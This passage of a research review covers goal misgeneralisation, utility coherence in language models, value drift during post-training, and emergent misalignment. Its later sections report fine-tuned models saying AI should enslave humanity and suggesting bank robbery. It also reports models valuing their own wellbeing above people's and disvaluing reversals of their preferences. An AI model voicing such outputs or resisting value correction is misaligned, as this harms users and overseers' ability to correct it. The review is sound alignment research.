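Both policies' training losses are within the tolerance, so ordinary training could end with either. If anything, it favours the proxy, which has the better average. The worst-case criterion rejects the proxy because the proxy's regret of 1 is twenty times the tolerance. The first theorem shows only that training could end with the proxy. It gives no probability of this because it does not model what is easy for networks to learn.

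Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier games. The proxies were the corner where the cheese usually was, a dish that usually held the cheese, and the keys. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mixture. The regret-based methods stored the levels on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and trained on those more often. One of these methods, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels.

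With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy in the corner and keys games unless it differed from the intended goal in about 10% of training levels. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner game. The strongest version of ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

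That version used a separate algorithm, which would not normally be available, to solve each level and find the highest possible reward. Without it, a method has to estimate the maximum from the agent's best result so far on that level. The estimate failed badly in the keys game. An agent rarely opens many chests by chance when there are few chests, so its best result was low and its regret looked small. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when separating levels were so rare that they seldom sampled one, unless their edits could create such levels.

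Better engineering may solve these problems, but two of the theory's assumptions are harder to meet. It assumes that developers can train on levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Developers could ensure both when the goal was to reach the cheese. If a goal depends on a distinction nobody has drawn yet, they could not deliberately generate levels that separate it from other goals, and even if such a level came up by chance, they might not know what reward to give. Other methods keep several candidate goals instead of choosing one in training.

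### What earlier training leaves behind

Most agents in these experiments learned a single task, whereas language models go through several stages of training with different aims. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how one stage affects the next. They trained 12 agents in mazes, each to reach one of 12 objects defined by colour and shape. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, for 108 agents in all. They trained a further 190 agents with a distracting object in some of the mazes.

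The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some with colours and shapes the agent had never seen. Nothing in training required consistent choices between such objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

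Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, with crosses having the most influence and black the least. In the earlier yellow gem experiment, however, colour mattered more than shape, so the same ranking of features may not hold for every network and game.

Features that agents had learned to favour in the first stage remained valuable to them after the second, even if the second goal didn't include them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the new one gained much less value than it would have done otherwise. Brown and Young reproduced these effects with a model that has only ten variables, against 4.8 million parameters in each agent. If all features are equally easy to learn and the network never confuses them, a stage of training with no distractor approximately changes the feature values *w* to

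$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v - \phi \cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

where *φ* marks the features of the current goal and *v* is the total value it needs for the agent to pursue it reliably. Training raises the values of the goal's own features equally until they add up to *v*, and leaves the rest alone. The next table works this out for *v* = 4.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
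|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the agent already values crosses when it starts learning about the black cross, so it has less need to value black. If it later had to choose between a red ring and a black ring, the model predicts that it would reach the red one first about 73% of the time, although its most recent goal was black.

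After fitting the model to agents trained in one stage, Brown and Young could predict the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for little of the variation. They ran each agent's training once, with one type of network and at most two stages. In language models, even further training on a narrow task can lead to broad misbehaviour, and it is not clear that adding up feature values would predict it.

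### Would a more capable network learn the intended goal?

Shah and colleagues listed the effect of scale as an open question in 2022. Nobody seems to have published an experiment yet that varies the size of an agent's network, or the richness of its representations, and counts how often the agent learns the intended goal. Brown and Young used networks of one size. The closest evidence comes from classifiers and is mixed.

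In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that more pretraining makes a language model more likely to favour the intended rule when its training examples also fit a superficial one. They compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. They trained each version to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and had "the" somewhere before "a" (the superficial rule). They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Models with little pretraining could represent the grammatical rule, since they learned it when it was the only one that worked, but they strongly preferred the superficial rule when both worked. Only the version pretrained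 on about 30 billion words favoured the grammatical rule with some regularity. Models with more pretraining also generally needed fewer counterexamples to the superficial rule before they switched to the grammatical one.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that richer concepts lead to better goals. But RoBERTa learned the concept long before it came to prefer using it, so a developer who finds the intended concept in a network still knows little about whether the network will use it.

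*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found the opposite effect of size in image classifiers trained on pictures in which each object usually appeared against the same kind of background. When researchers gave the exceptions extra weight in training, a common way to teach a classifier to ignore the background, larger networks made more errors on the exceptions than smaller ones did. Networks of every size did badly on the exceptions without this correction. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise concludes that scaling up has not stopped models from relying on shortcuts. In its experiments, training on smaller batches of examples weakened this reliance, so size is not the only factor.

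Barzdukas and colleagues repeated their experiment on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and in every model, training on one label harmed performance on the other. They had built the two characters into each model beforehand, so the result shows that larger models can fail this way, but not how often they would without that step.

A better world model might even make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one to predict the effects of its actions and one to judge those effects. If the judging model is biased, improving the predictive model makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

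The findings of Cruz and colleagues suggest that whether a network learns the intended concept depends on how easy that concept is to detect compared with its rivals. More pretraining made grammar a stronger rival to word order in RoBERTa. It is less obvious that more pretraining would favour the concept of a safe diamond over that of a diamond that looks safe, since both would probably become easier to represent. Researchers could begin to test this by repeating the CoinRun and maze experiments with networks of several sizes, and measuring how many levels with a moved coin each network needs before it goes for the coin.

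## Do larger language models have more coherent values?

Researchers can infer a CoinRun agent's goal from where it runs, but a language model mostly produces text, so they usually infer its preferences from its choices between pairs of described outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Utility Engineering* to argue that language models' preferences fit a single ranking more closely as the models become more capable. If they are right, capable models have something like the utility function that most theory about ontological shifts assumes.

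### From choices to utilities

The researchers gave the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with one letter. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, so that a bias towards the letter A would cancel out. Testing all 124,750 pairs was impractical, so they concentrated on outcomes whose utilities seemed close and which they had compared least.

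They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a noisy quantity. Every time the language model considers an outcome, its utility comes from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which *σ* is 1 for every outcome. With that version, suppose that a 10% fall in global poverty has a mean utility of 2, the discovery of a new species 1, and a kayak 0.

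| Choice | Difference in means | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less poverty over new species | 1 | 0.76 |
| New species over kayak | 1 | 0.76 |
| Less poverty over kayak | 2 | 0.92 |

The first two probabilities determine the third, so the third comparison tests whether the utilities fit the language model's choices. If the model chose the kayak over less poverty 76% of the time, its preferences would form a cycle, because it would prefer less poverty to the species, the species to the kayak, and the kayak to less poverty. No utilities can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit would make all three equal and predict 50% for every pair. Someone could exploit an agent with such preferences by charging it a little for each swap until it had its original option back.

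### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mostly used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a proxy for scale. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately, and probes recovered them more accurately from the models' internal activity.

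Other signs of consistency grew stronger with scale. The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the fall in cycles may come from more decisive answers rather than a more consistent ranking. In the example above, a single answer to each of the three questions would form a cycle about 10% of the time, even though the mean utilities are perfectly ordered. Tripling the gaps between the mean utilities would cut this to about 0.03% without changing their order. Decisive answers are also easier to predict with a fitted utility function. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answer more decisively, and they treat this as a form of coherence too.

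### What the rankings contain

Coherence means only that a model's choices fit one ranking. A model that always preferred a kayak to less poverty could be perfectly coherent. To study the content of the rankings, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number *N* of units of some good *X*, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Comparing the curves for two goods gives an exchange rate. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

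More capable models produced more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. More capable models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, with exceptions, but their attitude to other kinds of power did not change with scale. Larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. The researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

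Some of the more troubling preferences have persisted. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians.

### Testing preferences one step at a time

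Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers a generator to a kayak should also prefer a better generator to the kayak. The researchers turned each statement they took from *Utility Engineering* into a "ladder" of seven versions, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised 35 of them. GPT-5.5 then ran three checks on 146 ladders: it chose between pairs of versions, looked for steps that changed more than the intended property, and put shuffled versions in order. The experiment used the 100 ladders that remained. The second check was lenient, since only 9 ladders passed it outright and the researchers kept another 115 with inconclusive results. But the tested models mostly agreed with the intended order, choosing the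 better version about 97% of the time on average when they directly compared two from the same ladder.

Each model then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per version, which should never fall as the version improves. The percentages below are the share of the 3,000 curves that never fell. "Reasoning on" means the model worked through the question before answering.

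| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. Llama-3.1-8B, a much less capable model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with reasoning than without it.

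Cycle counts miss these failures for two reasons. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 rarely include two close versions of the same thing, so the test seldom checks whether a small improvement has the right effect. A curve can also fall without creating a cycle. If a statement wins all 20 comparisons at the fifth step and 19 at the sixth, the curve counts as a failure, although the model clearly prefers both versions to the alternative.

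The percentages are therefore a much stricter measure than a cycle rate, and they make the models look less consistent than they are. If falls were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, GPT-5.4-Mini's 74.3% would mean a fall at about 5% of steps, and GPT-5.4's 58.6% a fall at about 9%. The models also responded to the ladders, since for about 95% of them the version's position helped predict choices the researchers had held back.

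The measure can also give scores that are too high. Because the researchers swap the order of the options, a model that always answered "A" would choose each option half the time at every step, and the resulting flat curves would all pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average, so some of its high score may come from ignoring the improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from capability. Their results are evidence against coherence simply rising with model size, but their best comparison covers only three sizes of one model family. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, might make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this. They also found that models were less coherent on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, but they used only one ladder about religion, three about personal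 freedom and four about life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data.

### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. However, the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

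Changes to the situation have larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple games, but that hiding the social context could change their choices. Neither result proves incoherence, because someone buying a treat has a reason to spend more, and a player who doesn't know that another person is involved has less reason to share.

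Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options, and interpreted this as indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave these neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions. Indifference could also explain some of the falls in the ladder experiment, because a model with no real preference between two statements still has to pick one, and its pick may change arbitrarily when one of them improves slightly.

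Mahajan and colleagues also measured how well each model's stated ranking of 16 values matched the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They then compared this match with the models' capability, measured by a combined index of benchmark results that was available for 16 of the models.

| Neutral answers allowed | Rank correlation between match and capability | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
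| In neither test | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| Only when stating values | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| In both tests | −0.04 | 0.88 |

Only the middle version supports the idea that more capable models act more consistently with what they say they value. It seems the most sensible of the three, because it excludes weak stated preferences but still requires a decision in each dilemma. But one significant result out of three, from 16 models, is not much evidence.

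### Do stated preferences predict behaviour?

The answer depends on what the model has to do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models' advice on where to donate closely followed those preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

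The preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, two showed no clear relationship, and one tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect when the models carried out complex tasks as agents.

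Zhou and Ackerman tested the same idea with writing. The utilities they fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know the outcomes preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

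The models could have written better, since the judges preferred their texts 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Texts written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause, so the cause could matter. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Their main result suggests that a high fitted utility does not work as an incentive, at least for writing. One reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* pointed out that it is hard to make lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic.

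There is also evidence that models' values influence their answers when they shouldn't. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models gave different estimates when a number below the threshold would help the cause instead. When asked to choose randomly between leisure activities for a user, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the ones they had said, in a separate conversation, that they preferred. In an exploratory test, models acting as agents worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

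That last result conflicts with the null results for agents and writers and needs replication. Apart from it, stated preferences predict behaviour best when the model's answer directly selects an outcome, and poorly when the outcome is a reward for doing something else well. Even direct choices can differ from stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences measured with questions to predict what models would do in the last round of economic games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the models would earn for themselves.

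### What grows with scale

The evidence supports the limited claim that, among the models available in early 2025, more capable ones gave firmer answers that fitted a single ranking better. Newer models may already score too high on that measure to improve much. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, a utility function predicted 93.6% of held-out choices by Qwen3.5 9B, close to the average for all seven models, although the study used less varied outcomes than the original 500. Scores on the stricter ladder test do not rise steadily with size, and the behavioural studies did not set out to compare models of different sizes.

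Neither *Utility Engineering* nor *Incoherent Values?* measures whether values stay stable when a model's concepts change. The first compares different models on fixed descriptions. If two models rank "AIs gain the legal right to own property" differently, they may value the same thing differently or understand the description differently. The ladders present new cases, but each step only changes the amount of a property the model already understands. A model could prefer larger diamonds at every step without having a settled view on diamonds made of carbon-14.

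Even perfect coherence would not settle that question. De Blanc's corridor agent had a complete and consistent ranking of four squares, but it still needed a translation before it could evaluate a corridor of five.

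## Does further training change values a language model already has?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of several language models throughout post-training and asked each copy the same 550 questions. This let them track how a single model's values changed, which comparisons between small and large models do not show. The questions covered 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots.

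Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get the copy's stance. If the average probability of support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during a stage of training, the drift is 0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. The measure covers only what a model writes about a topic, and the experiments with essays and grant abstracts showed that a model's stated preferences can have little effect on how well it does a task.

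### Where the stances come from

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues started from base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and others on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model had generated.

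On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets. The researchers classed 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral, often because GPT-3.5 had declined to take a side, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so their effect on the model's opinions was unintended.

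It is doubtful that this stage changes values the model already had, because a base model has no settled way of answering questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that three base models chose the first option listed for at least 94.9% of survey questions, and decided that such answers could not count as preferences. Later stages of training are a better test, because by then the model has stances that training could change.

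### The value gap

The usual next stage is preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two popular datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and concluded that this stage hardly changed the models' stances.

That is fair for DPO, which changed no stance by more than 0.13 on the three topics the researchers tabulated for UltraFeedback. But SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 and support for action on climate change by 0.27. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 change from Alpaca, which the researchers present as evidence that supervised examples shape values.

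The researchers suspected that the datasets, rather than the algorithms, were responsible for the small changes. The value gap of a pair is the distance between the stances of the preferred and rejected answers, with a maximum of 1.41. If the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.8 for support, 0.2 for neutral and 0 for opposition, and the rejected one has 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the gap is only 0.14. Most pairs in both datasets had a similarly small gap and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so they provided little training signal to change a model's stance.

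To widen the gap, the researchers had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one strongly for a position and one strongly against it. They trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model after WildChat.

| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
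|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference training can therefore overturn a model's stances if the responses in each pair express different values and the algorithm allows the change. PPO trains the model to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare world models. Bhatia and colleagues found that a smaller penalty allowed more drift.

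DPO also uses a reference model, but in a different way. If π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, *w* is the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one, training tries to increase

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi(l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]$$

This is the change in the log odds between the two answers since the stage began, multiplied by a constant, β. The model's final stance therefore depends on the starting odds. If only two answers are possible and training multiplies the odds of the preferred one by 20, its probability rises to 0.90 if it started at 0.30, but only to 0.51 if it started at 0.05.

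Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already favours and moves it only part of the way towards others. The immigration results fit this description, but the abortion results do not, since the probability of opposition rose by 0.90. On the death penalty, the probability of opposition rose by 0.81 when training preferred opposition, while the probability of support rose by only 0.30 when training preferred support.

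It is also unclear how well PPO preserves stances in general. For models first trained on Alpaca, the paper reports much larger changes under PPO, including a rise of 0.54 in opposition to progressive economic policies. But it gives identical drift figures for a Llama and a Qwen model on every topic, so at least one set must be a mistake.

### Five training paths

Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data more closely. They chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They used half of the questions for training, in 25 paraphrases each, and the rest to test whether a preference would extend to new questions. One group's share of the training answers ranged from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points.

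Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, ignoring answers that match neither:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If a model gives the Democratic majority's answer to 66 questions, the Republican majority's to 22 and some other answer to 12, its score is 66/88, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees with both groups equally often. If the model favors the same party as its training mixture, but more strongly, it has amplified the imbalance. A score of 0.85 after training on 70% Democratic answers would be an amplification of 15 points.

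All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a question and learns to favour the ones that earned more reward than the others. Each amplification figure below is an average of the published results for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three pairs of groups, on questions covered by the training data. The largest possible average is 25 points.

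The last column comes from a second experiment, which started with 11 versions of each model, ranging from one political extreme to the other. The researchers trained each version further with different mixtures in the final stage and checked whether any mixture could bring it back to equal agreement. In this experiment, the supervised path had a second supervised stage.

| Training path | Average amplification (points) | Versions that no mixture could bring back (Llama, Qwen, OLMo) |
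|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Supervised, DPO | 16.5 | At most 2 for each model |
| Supervised, GRPO | 8.9 | At most 2 for each model |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 4, 5, 8 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | 3, 7, 0 |

Part of the amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would match a 70% mixture exactly but score 1. When the researchers compared full probability distributions instead, some amplification remained, though it fell on every path, and most for supervised training. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On new questions, the models' preferences moved in the same direction as the mixture but by less.

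Supervised training on a balanced set of examples could remove almost any existing preference, but DPO on similarly balanced pairs left models close to where they started. DPO neutralised a strong preference only when a clear majority of the opinions came from the other side. Bhatia and colleagues also found that supervised examples reshape stances easily and that DPO's effect depends on the model's starting point. Liu and colleagues' pairs always set one group's answer against the other's, so the value gap was wide by design.

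The two studies differ more on reinforcement learning. PPO barely changed the values of the WildChat models, even with a wide value gap, while GRPO often changed a model's values a lot. However, Liu and colleagues set GRPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model to zero, so the difference may have little to do with the algorithms themselves. Even without this penalty, GRPO can fail to change a model with an extreme preference. Such a model may give the same answer every time it is sampled, so every sample earns the same reward and the model learns nothing. This would explain why some models could not return to equal agreement.

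### Models with the same answers but different histories

Two models can favour the same party even if one has always favoured it and the other has switched. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and political questions to test whether this history matters. They tried to push models towards the opposite party and measured the flip rate, which is the share of a model's answers for its preferred party that changed to the other party's. All the models in this table had two stages of training and ended with a Democratic score above 0.6.

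| Preference after the first stage | Told to ignore the question and give the other answer | Last training update halved | Trained on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Democratic | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers were harder to sway with instructions in the prompt than the others. But when the researchers halved the change that the last training stage had made to the weights, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped. Later training had evidently hidden the earlier preference without erasing it. The comparison isn't exact, because models with quite different scores count as Democratic, but it shows that a model's current answers are not enough to predict how stable those answers are.

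### From insecure code to general hostility

In these experiments, the training data contained the opinions that the models learned. In 2025, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and others reported a stranger case, in which narrow training changed behaviour that did not appear in the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and called the result emergent misalignment.

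According to Nature Asia's *Unaligned Large Language Models May Spread Harm Between Tasks* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article later published in *Nature*, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned version answered that AI should enslave humanity.

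*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in two control experiments, in which Betley's team trained models on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested as educational material. Writing insecure code for a class is helpful, whereas slipping it into a customer's program is malicious. What the model learned therefore seems to have depended on what the answers implied about their writer's character.

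Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in many fields besides code. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and on correct answers to the same questions as a control. All the incorrect datasets made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it cannot be only a loss of safety training.

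Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. Because a reward is a single number that doesn't describe a character, they took the result as a sign that the model already had a suitable representation for training to find. The model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

### Features for a persona

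Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity and ranking its 2.1 million features by how much more strongly they fired after the model was trained on incorrect answers. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000, adding the feature's direction to the model's activity while it wrote. The feature with the strongest effect fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts to play a persona without rules. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the models trained on incorrect answers.

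Narrow training may have broad effects because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character while learning to predict text. The model predicts bad medical advice better when it imitates a malicious character, so training it to give such advice strengthens its features for malicious characters. This also makes it more likely to show those characters' other habits. Many of the assistant's apparent values may therefore depend on the model's concept of what kind of character the assistant is.

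Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with good advice in the same field as a control. Models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on good advice. The next table gives the percentages for three of the models.

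| Model | After harmful medical advice | After good medical advice | Highest rate from adding one feature to a model trained on good advice | After adding one safety-related feature to the model trained on harmful medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 0.4 | 24.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 2.5 |

In the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, training on harmful medical advice produced 35% misaligned answers, while adding one feature for a harmful persona produced 62% on its own. The features that restored good behaviour related to things like the assistant's role, safety warnings and polite expressions of uncertainty. The researchers chose the best features and strengths using the same kind of test that they report, so the figures may somewhat overstate the effects. Chance is an unlikely explanation, however, because when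 they added 50 randomly chosen features to each of three models, almost none produced coherent misalignment.

The evidence fits a family of related character concepts better than one concept of the assistant, and it does not support a single switch between good and bad. Wang and colleagues found ten features that strongly affected misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a satire feature did cause factual errors. Vetter and colleagues found that only about a fifth of their candidate features could make a model misaligned, and the features that did so most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse misalignment in every field.

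### How easily does good behaviour return?

Ordinary training, like steering, can restore good behaviour. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

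The model retrained on health advice lost most of its general hostility, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not fully returned to its original level even after 180 training steps. The findings on political opinions also call for caution, because a preference that later training had reversed came back when the researchers halved the last update. Nobody in these studies tried this on a model recovering from emergent misalignment.

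Further training can also change a model internally before its misalignment score rises. When 5% of the training examples were malicious or incorrect, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became measurable when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect.

It is unclear how often this would happen outside the laboratory. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found stories of villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these human-written texts made the models incoherent but did not reliably make them misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes did make them misaligned, though less strongly than training on harmful advice, with at most about 11% of answers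 misaligned. The pairs may have had this effect because of their format or because of something about machine-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly attaches a persona the model already has to the assistant, rather than teaching the model a new one.

They also acknowledge criticism that the standard test is unrealistic and sensitive to its design. The test uses eight open questions, and another language model judges the answers. In a separate study with the same judging method, the judge and two human raters agreed more than 90% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned. This agreement supports the scoring but not the choice of questions.

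### New data without new concepts

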